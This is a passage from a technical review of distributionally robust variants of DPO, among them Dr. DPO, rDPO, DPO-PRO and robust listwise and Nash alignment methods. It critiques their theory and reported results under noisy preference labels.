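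The same confusion affects their main theorem, which is that, with enough data, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the average loss under any distribution in the ball. The equally weighted dataset lies in every ball, and its average loss in the example is 0.8, but the Dr. DPO loss at $\beta' = 1$ is only 0.59. The proof bounds the average of $h$ from above, which bounds the loss from below, up to a constant that the proof drops. Dr. DPO therefore lacks the kind of guarantee that DRO gives.

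### Why a best case can make sense

The case for Dr. DPO is that a KL ball around the noisy dataset can contain the clean distribution. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the distribution that leaves out those pairs and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL divergence of $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$ from the dataset, so a ball with a slightly larger radius contains it. With 40% flipped, the radius has to be about 0.51. The developer wants to train on this clean distribution but can't tell which pairs to leave out. If the policy already ranks most pairs correctly, the flipped pairs will tend to have the highest losses, and the lowest-loss distribution in the ball will be close to the clean one.

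At the first training step all pairs have equal weight, as in KLDPO, so Dr. DPO behaves like DPO. As long as most labels are right, these early updates move the policy in the right direction, and pairs with flipped labels then begin to lose weight. Dr. DPO also risks down-weighting correctly labelled pairs that the policy ranks wrongly early on.

A second argument supports the default value of $\beta' = 1$. There, $\exp(h)$ is simply the probability $p$ of the recorded label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of its mean. If annotators flip a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels, a mean of $\bar p$ on the clean labels becomes

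$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\bar p + \varepsilon\,(1-\bar p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\bar p.$$

For any $\varepsilon$ below one half, this rises with $\bar p$, so the policy that maximises the mean on noisy labels also maximises it on clean labels, and the developer doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$. Ordinary DPO lacks this property because it averages logarithms, and a few confident mistakes can dominate that average.

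The argument assumes a mean over the whole population, but the published code takes the mean over each minibatch. If a batch contains only one pair, the weight is always one and Dr. DPO reduces to DPO. A developer who splits a batch over many processors would have to collect the losses from all of them before computing the weights, as Xu and colleagues do for KLDPO.

Dr. DPO gives easy pairs the most weight, but it does not train mainly on them. The gradient with respect to a pair's margin is the pair's weight times the slope of the DPO loss, so its size is proportional to $p^{1/\beta'}(1-p)$. At $\beta' = 1$ this is largest at $p = 0.5$, so the update depends most on pair 3, where the policy favours neither response. The gradient for pair 4 is 1.4 times as large as for pair 1, compared with nine times under DPO and 61 times under KLDPO.

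The pull also goes to zero as $p$ does, so a label has almost no influence if the policy is sure it is wrong. Statisticians call this property redescending. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, claim that no earlier variant of DPO, including Dr. DPO, has it. Their proof normalises Dr. DPO's weights over the flipped pairs alone, which cancels the reduction those pairs should receive. When the weights are normalised over the whole dataset, as in the actual loss, Dr. DPO seems to have the property. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the influence of a flipped pair by $p^\gamma$, which has the same form as Dr. DPO's weight with $\gamma = 1/\beta'$.

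### Names for the two directions

Outside the literature on preference data, several groups have separated best-case from worst-case reweighting. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) puts both in one formula:

$$\frac1t \log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{t\,\ell_i}\right).$$

With $t = 1/\tau$ this is the KLDPO objective at a fixed temperature, and with $t = -1/\beta'$ it is Dr. DPO. As $t$ approaches zero, it becomes the ordinary average. Positive values of $t$ give more weight to rare examples with large losses, and negative values give them less. Li (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, uses positive tilt for fairness between groups and negative tilt for robustness to outliers. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, call negative tilt the robustness regime and prove guarantees for it when the training data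 contain noisy outliers, even if the loss is unbounded.

"Robust" therefore has two meanings that conflict here. In statistics, a method is robust if a few bad data points cannot distort its results, while in DRO it is robust if it still performs well on the worst nearby distribution. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) points out that the worst distribution in a total-variation ball tends to push outlying points further out, which is the opposite of resisting corrupted data.

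In operations research, Jiang and Xie (2021) developed the best-case version under the name *Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, for problems in which outliers make the loss very large or infinite, and showed how to combine it with DRO. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* builds a transport ball around contaminated data and minimises the best-case loss within it. The rationale is that statisticians clean their data before using it, so a good robust estimator should be optimistic. *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (2021) shows that, under fairly mild conditions, either a best-case or a worst-case decision, depending on the problem, can do better on new data than the decision that optimises the plain average.

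Optimism makes training harder to analyse because the minimum of several convex functions usually isn't convex, whereas their maximum is. Jiang and Xie (2024), in *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, name this lack of convexity as the main difficulty of the approach. For a log-linear policy, DPO and KLDPO have convex losses, but Dr. DPO's loss can have several local minima, so where training ends may depend on its early steps.

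The two directions can also be combined. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that sensitivity to outliers was one direct cause of DRO's poor and unstable results. They set aside the fraction of examples with the highest losses and apply DRO to the rest. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes this kind of filter as an extra "optimistic" layer. In the batch of four, setting aside the worst quarter removes pair 4, and the KL weights at $\tau = 1$ for the other three pairs are then 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44. *Contextures* (2025) reports that this approach was much better and more stable than plain DRO on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, with groups defined by race and sex. The filter assumes that errors have higher losses than neglected groups, and the developer must choose the fraction to set aside.

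### rDPO and a known flip rate

A more direct way to deal with wrong labels is to assume that they occur at a known rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, suppose that each label is flipped with the same probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the prompt and the answers. Their loss, rDPO, combines the DPO loss $\ell(m)$ for the recorded label with the loss $\ell(-m)$ for the opposite one:

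$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the true label has margin $m$, the dataset contains that label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the opposite label with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaging the rDPO loss over these two cases cancels the $\ell(-m)$ terms and leaves $\ell(m)$. On average, the rDPO loss on noisy labels therefore equals the DPO loss on clean labels.

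rDPO doesn't try to identify the wrong labels. It adds the same constant, $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, to the pull of every pair, flipped or not. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the constant is 0.125, and at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ it is 2, more than twice the strongest pull a pair can have under DPO. Flipped pairs then push harder in the wrong direction, but the correct pairs outnumber them. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the parameter error of a log-linear policy shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, as it does for DPO on clean data, provided that the answer pairs cover all the features. The noise multiplies the number of pairs needed by about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

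Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the corrected rDPO loss equals $\ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}m$, which falls without limit as the margin $m$ grows. A flexible policy trained on one label per pair could keep lowering it, so rDPO depends on early stopping or on a limit on the parameters, such as the one in the theorem.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews with 40% of the preference labels flipped. After 1,000 steps the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO and 0.88 for DPO, while DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. This test satisfies the assumption exactly, because they flipped the labels at random themselves. In real data the flip rate is unknown, and they propose choosing it by cross-validation. Wu and colleagues object that explicit noise estimation is demanding and may miss more complex kinds of noise, and they offer Dr. DPO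 as a way to avoid estimating the noise.

### Flipped labels on Anthropic HH

The main experiment uses Anthropic HH, a collection of about 170,000 dialogues, each with two final replies and a human preference label. Wu and colleagues swapped the two replies in 0 to 40% of the training pairs, then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, for one epoch with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta' = 1$. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs on which the policy's implied reward is higher for the preferred reply. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the policy's reply over the dataset's preferred reply.

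| Measure and share of labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 0% | 63.63 | 64.37 | 66.22 |
| Accuracy, 10% | 62.27 | 62.72 | 65.38 |
| Accuracy, 20% | 61.28 | 62.53 | 64.19 |
| Accuracy, 30% | 58.54 | 60.56 | 62.65 |
| Accuracy, 40% | 55.23 | 57.11 | 58.83 |
| Win rate, 0% | 54.36 | 52.15 | 56.67 |
| Win rate, 40% | 49.00 | 53.54 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO is the most accurate of the three at every noise level, but most of its lead over DPO exists before any labels are flipped. It leads by 2.6 points at 0% noise and by 3.6 points at 40%. Over that range, its accuracy falls by 7.4 points, compared with 8.4 for DPO. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead at 0% to errors already in the data, which is plausible because Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the labels in Anthropic HH are wrong.

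The win rates are harder to explain. Dr. DPO's win rate rises by five points when 40% of the training labels are flipped, although its accuracy falls. It also rises in a second comparison, at a temperature of 0.7, from 53.62% to 56.71%. Random flips add no information about what people like, so the improvement must come from something else. One possibility is that noisy labels slow the policy's movement away from the reference, which Wu and colleagues observed for DPO, and that GPT-4 preferred the replies of a less heavily trained policy. The improvement could also be chance, as the results have no error bars. Either way, Dr. DPO's lead of 12.7 points over DPO at 40% flipped labels is weak evidence that it resists noise better, because a win rate that can rise when labels are flipped is not a reliable measure of the damage from noise.

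An independent comparison by Fujisawa and colleagues found smaller gains. They flipped 40% of the labels in OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, and trained two larger models. Dr. DPO's win rate was 60.6%, compared with 58.0% for DPO, on the 8-billion-parameter model, and 62.0%, compared with 60.2%, on the 12-billion-parameter model. rDPO was slightly below DPO on both, and Hölder-DPO had the highest win rates, at 63.1% and 64.7%.

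Wu and colleagues report their largest gain on Reddit TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, in an experiment whose description mentions no added flips. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, the win rate rises from 46.70% with DPO to 71.29% with Dr. DPO. This gain seems too large to attribute to mislabelled pairs alone. Another possible cause is that Dr. DPO acts like DPO with a lower $\beta$, the reverse of KLDPO. For $\beta'$ above 1, and under the same assumptions as the KLDPO equivalence, Dr. DPO gives the same policy as DPO with $\beta$ multiplied by $(\beta'-1)/\beta'$. At $\beta' = 2$ this halves $\beta$. At the default of 1 the factor is zero, so only the end of training stops the policy from moving further from the reference. The TL;DR experiment used $\beta = 0.5$, five times the value for Anthropic HH, so DPO may have been too tightly constrained.

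Wu and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation on Anthropic HH, where Dr. DPO improved accuracy at each value of $\beta$ they tested. With 40% of the labels flipped, its policy was also slightly closer to the reference than DPO's (a KL divergence of 7.96 versus 8.32). A similar sweep of $\beta$ on TL;DR would show how much of the larger gain comes from the reweighting.

### A ball around the policy

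Wu and colleagues make a second claim, that ordinary DPO is already a form of DRO and that its $\beta$ is an inverse measure of a radius. They begin with the policy step of RLHF and replace its KL penalty with a limit:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\eta.$$

The multiplier on this limit is $\beta$, and for small radii it is approximately

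$$\beta \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{2\eta}}.$$

Quadrupling the radius therefore halves $\beta$. If the reference policy learned from poor text, which they call pointwise noise, a good policy lies further from it and the developer should lower $\beta$. In their experiments, the best $\beta$ fell as they raised the share of rejected replies in the reference policy's training data and left the preference pairs unchanged.

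The algebra is right, but this ball has a different purpose from an ambiguity set. It contains distributions over answers, and the developer picks the one with the highest reward, so a larger ball gives the developer more freedom. In DRO, a larger ball means more caution, because a ball around preference data contains distributions over prompts, answer pairs and labels, and the developer doesn't control which of these the model will meet. Lowering $\beta$ leaves every recorded pair with a weight of $1/n$ and gives no bound on the loss if German cooks replace American ones. Wu and colleagues recognise part of this difference in an appendix, where they write that DPO starts from a doubtful reference model and DRO from a doubtful training set.

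The choice of this ball still matters in practice. On Anthropic HH without added flips, Wu and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with another f-divergence, and the win rate fell from 54.36% to 41.17% at $\beta = 0.1$. Tuning $\beta$ for that divergence raised the win rate to 58.45%, above the 56.67% of Dr. DPO at its default settings.

### Wrong labels and minority views

Suppose again that the cooking assistant's prompts all look alike, and that 95% of the labels are for the recipe in cups and 5% for the one in grams. The methods differ in what they train the policy to learn from these labels.

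| Method | Probability of cups at the optimum |
|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 81% |
| Ordinary DPO | 95% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 99.7% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.05 | 100% |

If the grams labels are misclicks, the last three rows are right or nearly right. If the labels come from German cooks, Dr. DPO has discarded the only evidence that such people exist. Those pairs should get less weight if they are errors and more if they come from neglected users. Both explanations produce the same dataset and the same losses, so no rule that sets weights from the losses alone can be right in both cases. rDPO has the same problem with its flip rate, because a developer who sets it to 5% is assuming in advance that the minority is mistaken.

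The conflict is milder when the prompts show who is asking. In the earlier version of the example, 5% of the pairs had German prompts and a loss of 1.5, while the others had a loss of 0.2. Dr. DPO at $\beta' = 1$ cuts the German share of the weight to 1.4%, while KLDPO raises it to 16%. Under Dr. DPO, each German pair still has a slightly larger gradient with respect to its own margin than an English pair does, so the policy can learn the German preference, but more slowly than with DPO. A group with much higher losses would have far less influence.

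Fujisawa and colleagues explicitly treat the majority opinion as the truth and deviations from it as noise, which they consider reasonable for removing toxic text or following instructions. Where minority voices matter, they recommend distributionally robust methods instead. Their inspection of Anthropic HH also suggests that "noise" covers more than misclicks. Many of the pairs their method removed had prompts that a model should refuse, but both replies gave the information. With no good reply to choose, two careful annotators could reasonably disagree.

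## DPO-PRO: a ball around each label probability

When careful annotators disagree about a pair of answers, the share who prefer each answer is more informative than any one person's label. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) base DPO-PRO (short for "DPO with preference robustness") on this share in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers and a probability $q$ that people prefer the first answer. DPO-PRO keeps the prompts and answers fixed and puts a separate chi-square ball around each $q$, whereas the earlier methods put one ball around the distribution of whole preference pairs.

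### The case for changing only the labels

Kim and colleagues argue that a ball around the whole dataset is too conservative. Such a ball contains distributions that put heavy weight on very unlikely prompts or answers, and training against them may slow the model's progress on common prompts. The developer also controls how prompts and answers enter the dataset, so uncertainty about them should shrink as the dataset grows. Uncertainty about preferences remains, because annotators have different tastes and sometimes contradict themselves.

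DPO-PRO is no more conservative than robust optimisation over a whole-dataset ball of the same radius $\rho$. If a distribution differs from the nominal one only in its labels, its chi-square divergence is the average of the divergences for the individual pairs. DPO-PRO limits each of these to at most $\rho$, so every combination of label changes it allows also lies in the whole-dataset ball. That ball contains many other distributions too, so its worst-case loss is at least as high.

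In return, DPO-PRO gives up protection against prompt shift. The cooking assistant trains with the share of storage questions fixed at its spring level, even though these questions become more common in December. Collecting more comparisons in spring would only make the estimate of the spring share more accurate. The German prompts also keep their 5% of the weight, however high their loss. Kim and colleagues reply that many developers now train in rounds and refresh the prompts and answers each time. This helps if the new prompts come from current users.

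### The worst label probability

Let $m$ be the DPO margin of the first answer over the second. The loss is $\ell(m)$ if an annotator prefers the first answer and $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$ if they prefer the second. If the first answer wins with probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$p\,\ell(m) + (1-p)\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + (1-p)\,m.$$

With only two possible labels, the chi-square constraint becomes

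$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q} + \frac{(p-q)^2}{1-q} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |p-q| \le \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}.$$

The standard deviation of a single label is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the radius lets $q$ move by $\sqrt\rho$ standard deviations. The expected loss is linear in $p$ with slope $-m$, which puts the worst case at the end of the interval that contradicts the model:

$$\hat p = \begin{cases}\max\{0,\; q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } m > 0,\\ \min\{1,\; q + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } m < 0.\end{cases}$$

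Suppose that 70% of annotators choose the first answer and the radius is 0.1. The probability can then move by up to $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.145$. $\hat p$ is 0.555 if the model favours the first answer and 0.845 if it favours the second.

Each training step computes $\hat p$ for every pair in the batch and uses it in place of $q$ in the DPO gradient, which adds almost no computation. Each pair has its own ball, so $\hat p$ does not depend on the other pairs in the minibatch, unlike the worst-case weights in the earlier methods. The average gradient over minibatches is therefore exactly the gradient of the full robust objective.

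The proof of this result assumes that the worst probability is unique. This fails when the margin is zero, because every $p$ then gives a loss of $\log 2$, and all pairs start training with a margin of zero. The method still works because any $\hat p$ in the interval gives a valid subgradient there, but the published rule for ties depends on the order of the answers. In the example, the rule gives the popular answer a probability of 0.845 if that answer comes first and 0.555 if it comes second.

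### The probability closest to one half

The formula for $\hat p$ describes one training step. To find where training leads, suppose that the policy can fit each pair separately. The expected loss is convex in $m$ and linear in $p$, and $p$ lies in a closed interval, so the minimax theorem allows the minimum and maximum to change places:

$$\min_m \max_p \big[\,p\,\ell(m) + (1-p)\,\ell(-m)\,\big] = \max_p \min_m \big[\,p\,\ell(m) + (1-p)\,\ell(-m)\,\big].$$

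For a fixed $p$, the best margin makes the model's probability equal to $p$, and the remaining loss is the entropy $-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. Entropy rises as $p$ approaches one half. The robust optimum is therefore the probability in the ball that lies closest to one half. Once the ball contains one half, the best margin is zero. This happens when

$$\rho \ge \frac{(q-\frac12)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

For $q = 0.7$ the threshold is $0.04/0.21 \approx 0.19$.

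| Share preferring the first answer | Probability taught at ρ = 0.1 | Radius at which the margin becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.555 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 24.3 |

With a margin of zero, the model learns no preference from the pair beyond what the reference policy already has. Raising the radius further changes nothing, so DPO-PRO, like KLDPO, never reverses the majority's choice. Suppose 90% of American cooks choose the recipe in cups but only 30% of German cooks do. The ball includes the German share once its radius reaches 4, but even then the policy learns no preference between the recipes.

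### A penalty on confidence

Kim and colleagues also write the robust loss as the DPO loss plus a penalty. When the probability does not reach 0 or 1, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-PRO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|,$$

averaged over pairs. The penalty grows with the model's confidence in either answer. Its coefficient is largest when annotators split evenly and falls to zero when they all agree.

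Many margins end at exactly zero because of the absolute value in the penalty. At a margin of zero, the DPO loss pushes the margin towards the majority's answer with strength $|q - \frac12|$, and the penalty pushes back with strength $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$. If the penalty is stronger, the margin stays at zero. The lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of each coefficient, sets weak coefficients to zero for the same reason.

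The margin measures confidence relative to the reference policy, so the penalty does not correct overconfidence that the reference already had. The protection also weakens as $q$ approaches 0 or 1. If a judge model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99, DPO-PRO with a radius of 0.1 still trains towards 0.96.

A single binary label sets $q$ to 0 or 1, which makes the coefficient zero and the loss identical to plain DPO. DPO-PRO therefore needs several votes per pair, or a substitute such as a judge model's stated probability or the Bradley–Terry probability from a reward model's scores. For datasets without these, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with $1-\epsilon$ and 0 with $\epsilon$. Every pair then has the same coefficient, whether its label is clear or doubtful.

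### Switched labels on UltraFeedback

The main experiment uses Phi-3-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, and UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 60,000 comparisons. The true preference $q^*$ comes from the scores of a reward model, Eurus-7B. Kim and colleagues switched labels at rate $\alpha$ by training on $q_\alpha = (1-\alpha)q^* + \alpha(1-q^*)$. They measured the average reward of the trained model's answers and how often GPT-4o-mini preferred them to the dataset's preferred answers.

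| Method | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 0.3 | Reward, α = 0.6 | Win rate (%), α = 0 | Win rate (%), α = 0.3 | Win rate (%), α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 877 | 729 | 400 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 898 | 754 | 419 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 924 | 713 | 447 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 913 | 695 | 500 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 781 | 656 | 499 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

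Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beats the other two methods at every noise level on the measures that use the reward model. However, it scores below both at all three radii when $\alpha = 0.3$. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this in a companion paper, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025).

The closest-to-one-half result predicts the failure at $\alpha = 0.3$. Switching labels changes the distance from one half by a constant factor:

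$$q_\alpha - \tfrac12 = (1-2\alpha)\big(q^* - \tfrac12\big).$$

At $\alpha = 0.3$ the factor is 0.4, so a pair to which Eurus-7B gives a preference probability of 1 enters training with $q = 0.7$. DPO-PRO moves $q$ further towards one half, to 0.555 at a radius of 0.1, when the right correction would move it back towards 1. This adds to the damage from the noise. As expected, the rewards at this noise level fall steadily as the radius grows.

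At $\alpha = 0.6$ the factor is −0.2, so the labels favour the wrong answer on average. All the label probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6, where a radius of 0.1 reduces every margin to zero. The optimum of the robust objective is then the reference policy. DPO-PRO probably beats DPO in this column because learning nothing is better than learning from reversed preferences. The table has no score for the model before preference training, which would show whether 499 is simply that model's reward.

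The results without noise ($\alpha = 0$) are also hard to interpret. If the rewards in the table are on Eurus-7B's original scale, gaps between answers may run to tens or hundreds of points, and Bradley–Terry turns a gap of 10 into a probability of 99.995%. DPO-PRO should then behave almost exactly like DPO, yet its rewards range from 781 to 924. The results have no error bars, and either Kim and colleagues rescaled the scores before computing $q^*$ or much of this range is variation between runs.

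Dr. DPO was the only earlier robust method in the comparison, and it may not have had a fair test. The appendix gives its loss with KLDPO's sign, so it is unclear in which direction the code reweighted the pairs. Dr. DPO also weights pairs by comparing them within a batch, and the training settings list two pairs per device. If each device computes its own weights, the method has only two pairs to compare at a time.

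### Reward functions for a maternal health programme

The second experiment involves ARMMAN, a nonprofit in India that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can make live calls to 210 of 2,100 mothers each week, and a planning algorithm decides whom to call by maximising a reward function. The language model writes that function from an instruction such as "Prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries". A function is hard to judge by reading it, because its quality depends on which mothers the algorithm chooses when maximising it.

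Kim and colleagues built the dataset from 190 instructions. For each instruction, they generated 20 reward functions, sampled 50 pairs of them and simulated the calls that would follow from each function. GPT-4o-mini then chose the better function in each pair ten times, which gave a label probability for each of the 9,500 pairs. They fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a radius of 0.1 and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with functions from the dataset.

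| Labels switched | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| 30% | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

DPO-PRO has the lowest win rate on the original labels and the highest after random switching. Its rise of almost 29 points is suspicious because switching labels at random adds no information. Dr. DPO's smaller rise on Anthropic HH is suspicious for the same reason.

The companion paper repeats the task with Phi-3-mini and adds a measure that does not depend on a judge model. This measure uses human-designed reward functions for the instructions, taken from earlier work, to score any schedule of calls.

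| Method | Reward, original labels | Reward, 30% switched | Win rate (%), original labels | Win rate (%), 30% switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4 | 13.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9 | 12.1 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 5,531 | 5,833 | 14.2 | 14.9 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 5,558 | 5,791 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7 | 14.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7 | 17.8 |

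On the human-designed rewards, DPO-PRO beats DPO at every radius, with and without switched labels. But every method improves when 30% of the labels are switched. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge's labels were already unreliable and that the extra noise kept the models from fitting accidental patterns in them.

The best setting supports a stronger version of this explanation. After 30% switching, all label probabilities lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and a radius of 0.3 reduces every margin in that range to zero. So in theory, the model with the highest reward and win rate in the table learned nothing from the preference data and only took small steps back and forth around its starting point. If that is right, the untrained reference policy would do about as well, which would mean that DPO made it worse. Testing that policy would show whether this is true.

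The Decision Language Model, an earlier method that doesn't use fine-tuning, scored higher than all of these, with a reward of 6,073 and a win rate of 24.8%. It simulates the effects of a reward function, uses Google's Gemini 2.0 to revise the function, and repeats the process. This takes longer as the number of mothers grows. It also sends the task to an outside provider, which a charity with sensitive data may want to avoid.

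### Rankings of several answers

Annotators sometimes rank several answers to a prompt instead of comparing two. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, also keep the prompt and answers fixed, but put a total-variation ball around the ranking. Their loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to $K$ answers. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $g_{(i)}$ is the policy's implied reward for the answer in position $i$, the loss is

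$$\ell_{\text{PL}} = \sum_{i=1}^K \left[\log\Big(\sum_{j \ge i} e^{g_{(j)}}\Big) - g_{(i)}\right].$$

A ball of radius $\rho$ lets a share $\rho$ of the probability move from the observed ranking $\sigma$ to any other. The worst case moves all of it to the ranking with the highest loss:

$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\ell_{\text{PL}}(\sigma) + \rho \max_{\sigma'} \ell_{\text{PL}}(\sigma').$$

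There are $K!$ possible rankings of $K$ answers, but sorting the answers by current score, lowest first, gives the one with the highest loss. Swapping two neighbouring answers changes only one sum in the loss, the one that includes the later answer but not the earlier one. The loss is higher if the later answer has the higher score, so repeated swaps that raise the loss lead to ascending order. For three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.72 if the observed ranking matches the model's and 3.72 if it is the exact reverse. At a radius of 0.05, the robust loss for the matching ranking is 0.87.

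With two answers, the penalty again discourages confidence, but it also applies to hard labels, because a total-variation ball can contain labels that nobody recorded. As in DPO-PRO, the worst case for one example does not depend on the rest of the batch. Wu, Qian and colleagues use this to show that, for a log-linear policy, the number of examples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest robust loss grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. In Mandal and colleagues' theorem for total-variation DPO, it grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$.

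Their offline experiments use the four answers that UltraFeedback provides for each prompt. One kind of corruption swaps the two neighbouring answers with the closest ratings, and a more severe kind promotes a lower-ranked answer to first place. Kendall's τ measures agreement with the clean rankings, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba:

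| Method | Clean rankings | Closest pair swapped in all rankings | Wrong answer first in 40% | Wrong answer first in all rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.316 | 0.281 | 0.302 | 0.039 |
| Total-variation DPO | 0.338 | 0.310 | 0.282 | −0.056 |
| KLDPO | 0.331 | 0.310 | 0.296 | −0.016 |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.362 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.103 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.05 | 0.347 | 0.327 | 0.329 | 0.146 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.10 | 0.340 | 0.319 | 0.293 | 0.076 |

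The two earlier robust methods beat DPO on clean rankings and on swaps of near-equal answers, but do worse when a bad answer takes first place. This fits the concern that worst-case weights are larger for wrong labels with high losses. Both methods also do slightly worse than DPO in the most severe test on a smaller Qwen3 model.

With a radius of 0.05, the robust method improves on ordinary Plackett–Luce in all eight corrupted conditions across the two models, though often by less than 0.01, and does slightly worse on clean rankings. With a radius of 0.10, it is worse than ordinary Plackett–Luce in nine of ten conditions. In the most severe test, much of the robust method's advantage over DPO comes from using the full ranking, which raises τ from 0.039 to 0.103 even without the robust adjustment.

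Wu, Qian and colleagues also trained policies on their own answers, ranked by a fixed reward model. Before this training, GPT-4 judged Qwen3-8B's answers better than the dataset's preferred answers in 24.6% of comparisons. After training with four answers per prompt, the win rate was 23.8% without the robust term, 24.2% at a radius of 0.02 and 28.9% at a radius of 0.05. The ordinary listwise method therefore brought no improvement by this measure. The researchers advise tuning the radius.

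### Preferences that form cycles

Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry both give each answer one score, so neither can represent preferences that form a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback works directly with a table of pairwise probabilities. It looks for a policy whose answers no competing policy can beat more than half the time, with a KL penalty that keeps both policies near the reference. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, add an ambiguity set around the table. For each prompt they solve

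$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \Pr\nolimits_p(\pi \succ \nu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\nu$ is the competitor and $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains every table $p$ whose KL divergence from the estimated one, summed over all pairs of answers, is at most $\rho$.

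DPO-PRO gives each pair its own radius, whereas here all the pairs for a prompt share one limit on the total shift. In the worst case, the shift falls on the pairs where a small change in probability does the most harm. Turning a 52–48 preference into a tie counts as about 0.0008 towards that limit, but doing the same to an 80–20 preference counts as 0.22. A policy that relies on many slim majorities is therefore more exposed than one that relies on a few large ones.

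The shared budget makes the problem hard because the competitor and the table have to be chosen together. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues replace the limit on the divergence with a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit, and update the policy, the competitor, the table and $\gamma$ at the same time. The resulting value never exceeds the true robust value, except by a small error from keeping the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Their convergence proof requires $\gamma$ to be at least $1/(4\tau)$, so the value may fall short of the true one by up to $\rho/(4\tau)$ unless a further condition holds. In their first experiment, $\tau = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.2$, so this bound is 1, the whole range of a win rate.

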